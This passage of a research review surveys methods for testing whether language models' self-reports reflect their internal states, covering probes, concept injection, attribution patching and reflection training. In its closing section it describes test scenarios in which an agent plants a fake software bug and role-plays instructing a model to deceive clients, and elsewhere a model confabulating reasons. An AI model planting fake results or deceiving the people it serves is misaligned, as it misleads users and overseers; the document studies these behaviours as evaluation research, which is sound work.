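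One of CARE's two versions was significantly the most accurate probe in 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test. In steering, one of CARE's versions had the strongest intended effect in 19 combinations, and the difference of averages had the strongest in the other 11. The shared direction also detected toxic statements about groups absent from training, with the highest average accuracy of any method in all three settings. On WildGuard, a separate collection of safe and unsafe prompts, it reached 79.7% with Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best other method.

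Karlekar and colleagues also suggest swapping the residuals between environments and measuring how much accuracy drops. In data they constructed for this test, the drop was close to zero when the shared direction encoded the whole concept, and large when the environments encoded it in conflicting ways. A large drop on real data would be a reason not to expect one direction to work in every environment.

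CARE depends on someone naming the right environments in advance and labelling the training examples by environment. It also depends on the 5% of examples that break the link between the concept and the environment. Without them, the two would always vary together, as in Jayabahu's ally trials, so the data could not separate them. The models are small, and none of the environments is a long conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies long contexts and many-turn exchanges as settings where probes struggle.

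### Features that drop out when the wording changes

Identifying a concept with a set of SAE features instead of one direction does not avoid these difficulties, because the set depends on the random start of the SAE's training and changes with rewording that leaves the concept the same. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which features were active on the noun in sentences like "This is a shovel", then added one to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the noun to keep its features and gain some for "yellow".

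Instead, between 20% and 60% of the original features typically switched off, and more did so with each adjective. If 50 features were active on "shovel", 10 to 30 of them would be missing from the longer phrase. The main results come from a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters, but models of up to 27 billion showed broadly the same pattern. (For SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, some loss is unavoidable, because each new feature has to displace an old one.)

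The information may still be in the model. In the middle layers, about 60% of the missing features had been active at an earlier layer. Most of those had faded to around zero on the noun by the layer where they went missing, and few were strongly negative. Bolik and colleagues considered whether overlapping features interfere with each other and whether more specific features replace general ones, but neither explained the whole effect. The absence of a few features that usually accompany "this claim is false" is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. A feature set needs to be tested across contexts, just as a probe does.

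### A procedure for the evaluator

The probe for "the user's suggestion is driving this diagnosis" worked on short questions. Before using it to check the medical model's self-reports in long consultations, an evaluator could take these steps.

1. List what else the probe might be detecting, such as the mere presence of a suggestion, a confident user, or agreement between the suggestion and the diagnosis. Collect cases in which each of these parts company with the concept. The deletion test described earlier supplies the labels.

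2. Sample the contexts where people will rely on the reports. These should include early and late turns, several specialties, negated and reworded suggestions, and consultations in which the model has argued for a diagnosis or taken on a character. Score cases about the consultation's own topic separately from generic ones, since the generic ones can look fine while the others reverse.

3. Hold out whole contexts, for example one specialty, all consultations above a certain length and one kind of role. Randomly chosen examples from familiar conversations are too similar to the training set to reveal a shift. Choose the layer, the threshold and the lowest acceptable accuracy before looking at the held-out results.

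4. On each held-out context, report the frozen probe's margin and its accuracy with both the old and a recentred threshold. Fit a second probe to part of that context and test it on the rest. Include a random direction for comparison, and repeat the training several times.

5. Stop using the probe in any context where its margin is negative or indistinguishable from zero, where its accuracy falls below the chosen minimum, or where it follows one of the rivals from the first step. If steering is part of the check, a change in the sign of its effect is also a reason to stop.

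If only the threshold has moved, recentring may be enough. If the frozen probe fails and the second one works, the information is still there, but the evaluator needs a new probe and new held-out contexts to test it on. If both fail, the evaluator cannot use the concept to judge reports in that context, and the failure is not evidence that the reports are false. If there are no labelled cases from long consultations, the evaluator should use the probe only on short ones.

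## Planting a known internal state and asking the model about it

When a probe and a self-report disagree, an evaluator usually can't be sure what state the model was in, and so can't tell which of the two is wrong. Jack Lindsey devised a test at Anthropic in 2025, called concept injection, that removes this uncertainty. Ben Brubaker, in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), calls it "a kind of targeted digital neurosurgery". The researcher plants a chosen concept in the model, such as "bread", and compares the model's reply with that known answer.

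### How a trial works

Lindsey first extracted a vector for the concept, usually with the "Tell me about" recipe that Zou and colleagues later adopted. He made 50 of these vectors from a random list of words. For some demonstrations he used matched prompts instead, for example subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters.

Lindsey then gives the model a prompt unrelated to bread. He tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and that only some trials contain an injection, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. He adds the vector at one layer, from the line break before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the model's reply.

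The result depends on the layer and strength of the injection. In Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models tested, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers. If the injection is too weak, the model does not detect it. If it is too strong, the concept dominates its response. With "dust" injected, the model reported a faint speck of dust, and with "vegetables" it replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

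A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, affirms an injection, names the right concept, and affirms the injection *before* mentioning the concept. The last condition is there because a model that has already written "ocean" could work out the answer by reading its own words. Here is how some typical replies would score if the injected concept were "ocean":

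| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| No injected thought | Miss |
| No injected thought, and the ocean remains calm | Miss, though the concept has leaked into the reply |
| Yes, something about apples | Detection with the wrong concept |
| Yes, something about the sea | Success |
| My mind feels like its usual ocean, which is odd, so yes | Failure, since the model may have read its own words |

Control trials use the same prompt without an injection to measure false alarms. Without them, a model that always answers "yes" would get a perfect score, as with the hint tests. The post *Mechanisms of introspective awareness* (Macar et al.) therefore credits a model with introspective awareness only if it reports an injection more often on injection trials than on control trials.

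Published detection rates can also differ because many researchers exclude garbled replies, which are common at high injection strengths. Suppose 400 of 1,000 injections produce garbled replies, and the model reports an injection in 240 of the other 600. The detection rate is 40% if only coherent replies are counted, but 24% if all replies are.

### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and Opus 4 did about as well. None of the models Anthropic offered to the public raised a false alarm in 100 control trials.

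These figures make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm. If half of 200 trials contain an injection, the model answers "no" 180 times, and 80 of those trials did contain one. A "no" therefore lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

A "yes" that is good evidence in the test could be poor evidence in settings where the state is rare. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the state occurred in only 1% of 10,000 conversations, the model would report 20 of the 100 real cases and could raise 297 false alarms, which would make about 94% of its reports wrong.

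Lindsey tested two more mundane explanations. Injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no". Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. The model might also claim an injection because that gives it an excuse to talk about the concept. He therefore changed the prompt to have the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could discuss the injected concept without claiming an injection. The detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

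Other results suggest that noticing an injection and knowing its content are separate abilities. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors, which have no known meaning, in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength. It noticed the *negatives* of concept vectors about as often as the concept vectors themselves, but the words it named for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made the words up, though it may have been right that something had been injected.

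Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to matter a great deal. Before it, no model detected injections at a rate above its false-alarm rate. Versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests sometimes raised many false alarms, though a few detected injections at rates well above their false-alarm rates.

The explanation in the prompt also helps. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but the reply suggested awareness of the concept in just 2 of 50 trials. Even in a successful trial, the experiment does not test the model's further descriptions, such as that a thought felt "overly intense" or arrived like a whisper.

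### Separating thoughts from text, and intended words from accidents

Lindsey tested whether injection works by making a model respond as if it had read the injected word. He gave models a sentence, injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's tokens, and asked either which word the model was thinking about or for an exact copy of the sentence. A grader matched the reported word to a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. All the models did well above chance at getting both right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. But the result is fragile, because removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt substantially hurt the Opus models' performance.

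In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injection to the model. Users can "prefill" Claude's reply by writing its opening words. Lindsey asked for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, prefilled a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. When he injected "bread" at the tokens of the earlier sentence, the model more often claimed the word as its own, sometimes inventing a reason for choosing it.

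Injecting some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" *after* the prefill. The model was apparently using its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word. But those activations need not record an intention. The injection could also have changed the model's impression of what the sentence was about, so that "bread" seemed a natural response. The model could still copy the sentence accurately, but this rules out only the crudest version of that explanation. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model and had no effect at the layer that worked best in the other two experiments. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for such reports rather than one general faculty.

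### Open models notice something but often can't name it

Outside researchers can't inject concepts into Claude, so they used open-weight models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on a large Qwen model and 26,272 on a large Llama model. Both models could detect that something was wrong, but they often named the wrong concept, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

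"Apple" was also one of the two words that a version of Claude Opus 4 named most often in its false alarms, so it may be a default guess that models make when they have no evidence. Wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right ones. The researchers steered throughout most of these replies, so a late correct answer may partly reflect the concept's growing influence on the text. A model could therefore be right that it was disturbed and still confabulate the cause.

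Some tests found no detection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no case that met Lindsey's standard, across many injection strengths and several layers of that very large model. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that language models do not report injected pain states. Its prompts ask the model to pick from five descriptions in random order and to rate the intensity of any change from 0 to 10. The pain result seems at odds with Lindsey's impression that Opus 4.1 was best at noticing abstract concepts with some emotional connotation. One possible reason is that developers train many models to deny having feelings, which could hide a detection.

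*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides evidence that a model can detect an injected concept even when it denies the injection. The researchers injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during earlier parts of the conversation and switched the steering off before the model replied, so the steering could not directly influence the reply. When asked plainly, the model almost always denied an injection, and its detection rate was 0.3%. The rate rose to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in language models might work, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

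The same prompt also increased how much the model's choice of concept revealed about the injected one, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. So this model has some access to content, though it struggled to name the concept without help.

The explanation more likely weakened the model's habit of saying "no" than taught it how to introspect. The team's post *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports similar shifts from explanations that were vague, that were mechanistically wrong, or that consisted of poetic remarks about resonance and echoes. A null result from one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is insensitive to injection, and this applies to the Llama 405B result too.

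In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B, which did best among the open models of similar size that they tried, detects an injected concept. They traced detection to two stages. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions, and these features suppress later ones that otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

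This explains several of the results above. The model answers "no" by default unless enough evidence of a disturbance builds up, so a denial doesn't mean that it looked for one and found nothing. Because the early features respond to so many directions, a model can detect a disturbance without identifying it. Macar and colleagues conclude that models can detect more than they ordinarily report. They cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a small adapter that detected up to 95.5% of injections of unfamiliar concepts, with no false alarms.

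### Better questions than yes or no

A model may say "yes" when asked about an injection only because the injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question, as *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) warns. Lindsey's control found no such effect in Opus 4.1, but each new model and vector needs its own check. *Introspection or entropy?* checks open models by testing whether injection also makes them answer "yes" more often to unrelated factual questions.

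Asking *where* the injection happened avoids the problem. Zou and colleagues had three fairly small models choose among ten positions, one of which carried the injected concept. All three beat the 10% expected from guessing, even when the position labels were shuffled or the tokens had not appeared in the training set. When the researchers replaced a token with the concept's own word and injected nothing, the models rarely picked that position, so they weren't just detecting the word. A commenter on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* ran a similar test with five sentences and found that accuracy rose with model size.

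A correct answer doesn't necessarily imply genuine access to internal states, though the commenter argues that it must. A bias towards "yes" can't produce a correct answer, but the model might only be picking whichever position looks strangest, without representing that its own activations have changed.

Questions about what was injected also need a baseline, because a model with "bread" injected into its activations may answer "bread" to almost any open question. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tests models that accept images, asks the model to name the main object in the picture, say whether a thought was injected, and identify that thought. The baseline prompt asks only for the object and the first word that comes to mind. If the injected word appeared just as often in the baseline, the reports of "thoughts" would be evidence of little more than steering.

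### Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's two conditions

A right answer, even to a well-designed question, doesn't show what sort of process produced it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026, revised August) sets two conditions that a test must meet before success can count as introspection in a strong sense.

Their first condition is privileged access, which here means that the input must not contain enough information to give the answer. This is slightly different from the sense used in the comparison with a second model. Their second condition is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state was manipulated". Lindsey has a similar requirement.

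A model can use an internal state without meeting the second condition. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses its own activations to do so, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and the injection would cause the report, but the rule would only be checking a length, not monitoring its own thoughts.

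They re-tested two kinds of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, researchers give a model sentences labeled according to its own activations and ask it to label new ones. Li Ji-An and colleagues had found that models can do this. Their sentences described actions, some of them wrong, such as telling a baby that you hate her. One set of labels came from a probe for wrongdoing, so a model could have succeeded by judging whether the actions were wrong, without using any knowledge of its activations.

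To separate the two, Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but one that no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always giving the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also taken labels from the directions along which activations vary most. A simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings (the numbers for each token before any layer has processed them) predicted these labels as well as the model did. These results show that the original success did not require access to the model's activations. They don't show that the model lacks access, since an arbitrary direction might be hard to report even with it.

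A study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same weakness. They gave a model prompts containing evidence against what it knew, such as a text that named Rome rather than Paris as the capital of France. They measured how strongly the model represented each answer, sorted the measurements into three groups and asked the model to predict which group each measurement fell into. Singh and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict. The table gives accuracy for each of the two answers.

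| | Llama 3 70B, known answer | Llama 3 70B, contrary answer | Gemma 3 27B, known answer | Gemma 3 27B, contrary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicting its own group | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier that sees two names | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier exploits simple facts such as how often a name appears in text.

Concept injection passes the first condition, because the prompt is identical with and without the injection. The trouble is with the second. On every injection trial, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are both true, and on every control trial both are false. A detector of oddities in general would score as well as a model that monitors its own activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added what they call a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with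 some concept and nobody touches its activations:

| Trial | Researcher altered the activations | Model's state is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| "Gaslight" prompt | No | Yes |

When the only available answers were injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B gave results like Claude's, with few false alarms on control trials and a fair number of detections. But they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three. Every prompt wording that worked with two answers failed with three.

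Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, and they don't conclude that language models can't introspect. They expect that training could teach a model to tell injections from prompts, but say this wouldn't prove second-order computation, since the model might have learned to recognise some signature of steering.

### Shiller's replication

The broadest comparison so far is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026). Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results several explanations other than introspection could account for. He also examined the relationship between accurate reports and denials that come from a model's idea of itself as an AI without mental states.

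Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can account for much of what looks like introspective access in open models. He thinks this generally undermines the case for introspection, but that it is too early for a definite conclusion. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, whose activations outsiders can't access. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers with access to those models to show that they differ from the open ones.

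This puts the burden of proof in the right place, at least for anyone who assumes, as he does, that present training methods needn't produce introspection. Lindsey ran some of the relevant controls on Claude, including the unrelated questions, but not a gaslight condition, which would take a small change to the prompt.

### The case for genuine access

People who believe that models have some real access to their internal states still have good replies. One concerns causal bypassing, where an intervention leads to an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state itself. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it to call itself a risk-taker. According to the post on Llama 405B, Morris and Plunkett argue that concept injection rules this out better than other tests do. A vector for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected,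 so it can't directly produce the words "yes, I detect an injected thought".

A general sensitivity to oddity also makes it hard to explain how a model names the planted concept correctly. With an oddity detector, Opus 4.1 might register that something is wrong, but not that it concerns constellations. A sceptic can answer that the model detects the oddity by one route and produces the concept's name by another, and the separate circuits in Gemma fit this account. But two separate routes could still give the model access to its internal state, just as a person can notice a smell before recognising it.

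The gaslight result can also be read another way. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread puts the concept of bread into its activations, so a model that then reports an injected thought about bread is right about the content but wrong about the source. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent its states without representing where they came from. Their result is strong evidence against the claim that models detect interventions on their activations, but weaker evidence against the claim that models can report which concepts are active.

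That weaker claim is the one an evaluator needs for self-reports, and evidence beyond the yes/no test supports it. In the prefill experiment, the effect depended on which word Lindsey injected, so sensitivity to any disturbance can't explain it. The Jacobian lens injections by Gurnee and colleagues also support the claim, since injections outside the lens directions mostly went unreported, even when they were stronger.

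*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds a missing comparison between disturbances of equal effect by pairing each injection with an "impact-matched" perturbation. If a model reports both equally well, it is probably responding to the size of the disturbance. If it reports the injected concept more accurately, its reports depend on what the researcher planted.

### Ordinary reasoning is not an anomaly

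Even if a model reliably detects and names injected concepts, an evaluator would still know little about whether its reports on how it reaches decisions are accurate. In these experiments, the researcher deliberately picks a concept unrelated to the prompt and injects it strongly enough to change the model's state, usually after warning the model to look out for it. Lindsey cautions that models never face this situation in training or normal use, and that it is unclear how his results carry over to more natural conditions.

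The medical model discussed earlier leans towards whatever diagnosis the user suggests. It always handles suggestions this way, so nothing unusual happens inside it when one influences its diagnosis. A circuit like the one in Gemma, which produces a "no" unless it detects a disturbance, would have nothing to detect. The model could pass every injection test and still report that it had considered only the symptoms.

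The reports also differ in content. "I detect a thought about bread" names one concept that is active now. "Your suggestion moved me from migraine to sinusitis" is a claim that one state caused another earlier, and that the diagnosis would have been different without the suggestion. None of the injection experiments requires a model to make a causal claim of this kind. The closest case, the invented reasons for saying "bread", is an example of confabulation.

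Researchers could plant states that resemble those arising in ordinary use. An evaluator could measure how strongly a concept is active across a few hundred normal consultations, keep the injection within that range, and place it where the concept would naturally arise. For the medical model, that would mean strengthening or weakening the representation of a suggestion the user actually made, without telling the model to expect anything. Detection rates would probably fall, since Opus 4.1 recognised little when Lindsey left out the explanation. But a report that changed with these small adjustments would be much better evidence about everyday self-reports than one that appears only when the injected concept is obviously out of place.

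## Testing whether the report and the decision share a cause

If an evaluator changes how a model makes a decision and the model's report changes to match, the report could still be ungrounded, because the intervention may have changed the decision and the report separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that fine-tuning experiments are vulnerable to this problem, which is the causal bypassing described earlier.

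Grounded and bypassed reports could be equally accurate on the test but differ in accuracy in a new context. In the earlier example, the invented condo buyer's weights for floor area and ceiling height swapped when the condo was for renting out. A model reciting a stored description would keep reporting the old weights, while a grounded report would change with the model's choices. Morris and Plunkett expect grounded reports to be more accurate in new contexts because training can't supply a stored description for every context.

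The ideal test changes the model's internal state in a way that can lead to an accurate report only through that state. Nobody can yet intervene that precisely. A more practical approach is to find which parts of the model produce the decision and which produce the report, and check whether they are the same.

### Agreement without a shared cause

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used steering to show how easily a model's self-reports and decisions can diverge. They had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters play two gambling games, one with cards and one with a balloon, in which trying for a larger reward risks losing it. In separate conversations, the models answered questionnaires about personality and attitudes to risk. The researchers added the same steering directions at the same strengths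 in both settings, and counted an effect only if it was well beyond the effect of random directions. The table counts combinations of method, model and test.

| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

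The instructions seem to affect both the report and the decision, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as being told to flip as many cards as possible. Removing a set of surface cues from these directions left only 32% of the effect on behaviour.

They then combined a direction that moves behaviour with one that moves self-reports. When both pushed the same way, reports and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more. The 91% agreement is just as troubling, because it came from two separate pushes and an evaluator could not have told that from the outputs alone.

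The choice of trait may explain part of this result. Directions taken from one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so these models may have no general taste for risk that a questionnaire could measure. Asking a model about the same preferences that drive its choices would be a fairer test of grounding.

### A model that learns to choose before it can report

Atkinson and colleagues built such a test from the preference-weight design of Plunkett and colleagues. They trained an adapter on Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, using choices made for 100 characters with hidden weights, but never trained it to report. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers now had two versions of one model that both decide well, but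 only the later one reports accurately.

To find where each version stored the preferences, the researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from either end, and noted when the choices and reports stopped following the intended weights. In the later version, the changes came five to six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if it appears early enough. If that machinery read its input at layer 40, say, a preference that first appeared at layer 45 could still affect the choice but not the report.

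The later version had also trained for longer, so this comparison can't show that location is what matters. Atkinson and colleagues therefore controlled the location directly in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and learned to choose but not to report when they trained an adapter on all of them. They restricted the adapter to some of the layers and left the others unchanged:

| Layers with a trainable adapter | Match between reports and choices |
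|---|---|
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Much better than with all 40 |
| Last 5, 10, 15 or 20 | About zero |
| Last 25, 30 or 35 | Negative |

A smaller adapter isn't enough, since small adapters in late layers did not help. The adapters in the last row covered some or all of the layers between 10 and 20, but they could also use later ones. Apparently, training tends to put the preferences in late layers when they are available, which makes the reports worse.

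This may be relevant to the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose reports were the opposite of their choices. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that training can form an early representation of the preferences, which supports accurate reports, and a late one, which doesn't. They also speculate that the small models form only the late one. That would explain inaccurate reports, but the reversal remains unexplained.

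### Attribution patching, step by step

Location is indirect evidence of a shared cause. Atkinson and colleagues tested for one more directly by measuring how much each part of an adapter contributes to the decision and to the report, then comparing the two.

The researchers first made pairs of models by freezing the early and late versions of the 32B model and training a very small adapter on each, for a single character that neither version had seen. Both adapters in a pair had the same data, settings and starting weights. The researchers kept a pair only if both models chose well (a correlation of at least 0.9) and gave usable reports. The match between reports and choices also had to be below 0.3 for the model built on the early version and above 0.9 for the one built on the late version. That left 32 pairs.

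Switching off every part of an adapter in turn would take a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients, which indicate how a small change in each number would affect the result:

1. Run the model with the small adapter fully on, and record its predictions where the answer appears. For a decision this is the token "A" or "B", and for a report it is the digits of the stated weights.
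2. Scale the adapter's contribution down to a fraction $\beta$ and measure how far the predictions move from the recorded ones. This distance, the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, is the loss $\mathcal{L}(\beta)$. It is zero when the adapter is fully on.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each adapter output, and multiply it by that output. Do this at seven values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and average the results.
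4. Average over 50 prompts for each task. This produces one long list of scores for decisions and another for reports.
5. Take the cosine between the two lists, which the researchers call attribution similarity.

Write $d_t$ for what one part of the adapter adds at token $t$, and $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the scaled-down version of $d_t$. Both vary with $\beta$. The part's score from step 3 is

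$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{\beta} \sum_t d_t(\beta) \odot g_t(\beta), \qquad \beta = \tfrac{1}{14}, \tfrac{3}{14}, \dots, \tfrac{13}{14}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The scores add up to roughly the total change in loss from switching the adapter on, so the most negative scores mark the most important parts. Several values of $\beta$ are necessary because a gradient describes only a tiny change. With three or fewer, the gap between the two groups of models was at most 0.10, but with four or more it settled at around 0.3.

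In an invented example, an adapter has three parts with decision scores of (-3, -1, 0). If its report scores are (-2, -1, 0), the same parts matter for both tasks and the cosine is 0.99. If its report scores are instead (0, -1, -3), the report depends mostly on a part that the decision doesn't use, and the cosine is 0.1.

In the experiment, attribution similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). The results by layer were similar. The adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reports and decisions in the faithful models, but at layer 38 for reports and layer 49 for decisions in the unfaithful ones.

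Gradient scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and ran the *other* task. They measured how much of the full adapter's effect came back:

$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full} \,\|\, \text{partial})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full} \,\|\, \text{none})}$$

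Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share. Even matrices picked at random recovered more in the faithful models, as one would expect if the two tasks use many of the same weights.

### How much the 32 pairs establish

Every faithful model in the pairs uses the late version of the 32B model and every unfaithful one uses the early version, so the difference in similarity could reflect anything else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000. When the researchers dropped the selection rules for ten pairs, the gap was still 0.21, but this doesn't address the problem.

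A better check compares characters within the same model. The early version reported the preferences of some of its 100 characters much more accurately than those of others, and Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the more accurately reported characters also had higher attribution similarity. They did, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375), which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The researchers call this a sign of life. Because the correlation is so weak, the case for a shared cause depends more on the layer-freezing experiments than the headline figures suggest.

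The method also can't judge a single model reliably. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.26 among faithful models and 0.10 among unfaithful ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the threshold is 0.3, about 56% of faithful models would pass and about 1% of unfaithful ones. Where half the models are faithful, a pass would raise the probability that a model is faithful from 50% to about 98%, but a fail would lower it only to about 31%. These probabilities hold only for models made the same way as the ones tested.

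The low scores of some faithful models may be correct. If attribution similarity measures grounding, such a model could be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, one that reports its weights accurately but through a process unconnected to its choices.

The model might also only be retrieving a description it learned in fine-tuning, an earlier worry that Singh and colleagues share. Shared weights are evidence against a separate description used only for the report, but the model might still retrieve the same stored preference in both tasks without monitoring how it decides. This hardly matters for a report that Gregor Samsa cares about noise, but it is a serious problem for a claim like "I carried the 1", which describes the steps of one particular computation.

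### A shared cause for answers and explanations

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, comes closer to testing particular answers. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used it on a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The training labels came from the original model's behaviour, and a penalty kept the fine-tuned model's answers close to the original's.

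The researchers took two questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint changes the model's answer and one where it doesn't. They copied the activation at one layer and token from the first prompt to the second and measured how far the answer moved:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for an output. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the first prompt's result. They measured the patch's effect on the explanation in the same way and compared the two effects across layers and tokens. The correlation was 0.89, so the activations that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation.

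A second model, trained on the same explanations without the penalty, had a correlation of 0.527 even though its explanations fitted the original model better than they fitted the second model. The answer and explanation prompts contain the same question, which may be enough to make some of the same tokens matter for both. A moderate correlation is therefore weak evidence of grounding unless the evaluator can compare it with the correlation for a model like this one.

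The accuracy of the explanations supports the same conclusion. Training had changed the first model's behaviour on some questions despite the penalty, so its training labels no longer matched what it did. On those questions, its explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. A model that had only memorised the labels would have kept describing the old behaviour.

### Changing behaviour by training a reflection

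In the experiments with characters, training the model on choices changed what it reported. If choices and reports depend on the same representations, training a model on what it says should also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

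The researchers interrupted the model at a random point in each of 10,000 tasks and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection in response, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's written guidance for Claude, included in the prompt. The researchers then removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the same reflection. They trained it only on these reflections, so the training included no examples of better behaviour in the tasks themselves.

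In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent fails to find a software bug and plants a fake one. The model then had to summarise progress. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example to overstate legal risks so that clients pay more. Another model graded the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

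To see whether the reflections' concepts caused the improvement, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which finds directions for words the model is disposed to say. They picked out words about ethics and reflection whose directions had become more active, such as "honestly" and "truth", and removed those directions from the model before and after training:

| Test | Before training | After training | Before, concepts removed | After, concepts removed |
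|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bug, removing the concepts undid nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged, so the removal probably did no general damage. The second test's result is less clear. Removing the concepts made the trained model much worse, but it also made the untrained model worse. With the concepts removed from both models, training still lowered the score by 0.25, compared with 0.33 when they were present. Most of that improvement therefore seems to depend on something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may come from concepts missing from their list or from changes that the lens doesn't capture.

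This adds causal evidence from the opposite direction. Concepts that the model learned to voice in one situation affected its behavior in another, where it voiced nothing. Removing the concepts removed the effect, so simple bypassing can't explain the result, at least on the planted bug. However, the reflections describe what *should* matter, not what drove a decision. The experiment supports a link between what a model can say and what it does, but doesn't show that any particular self-report is true.

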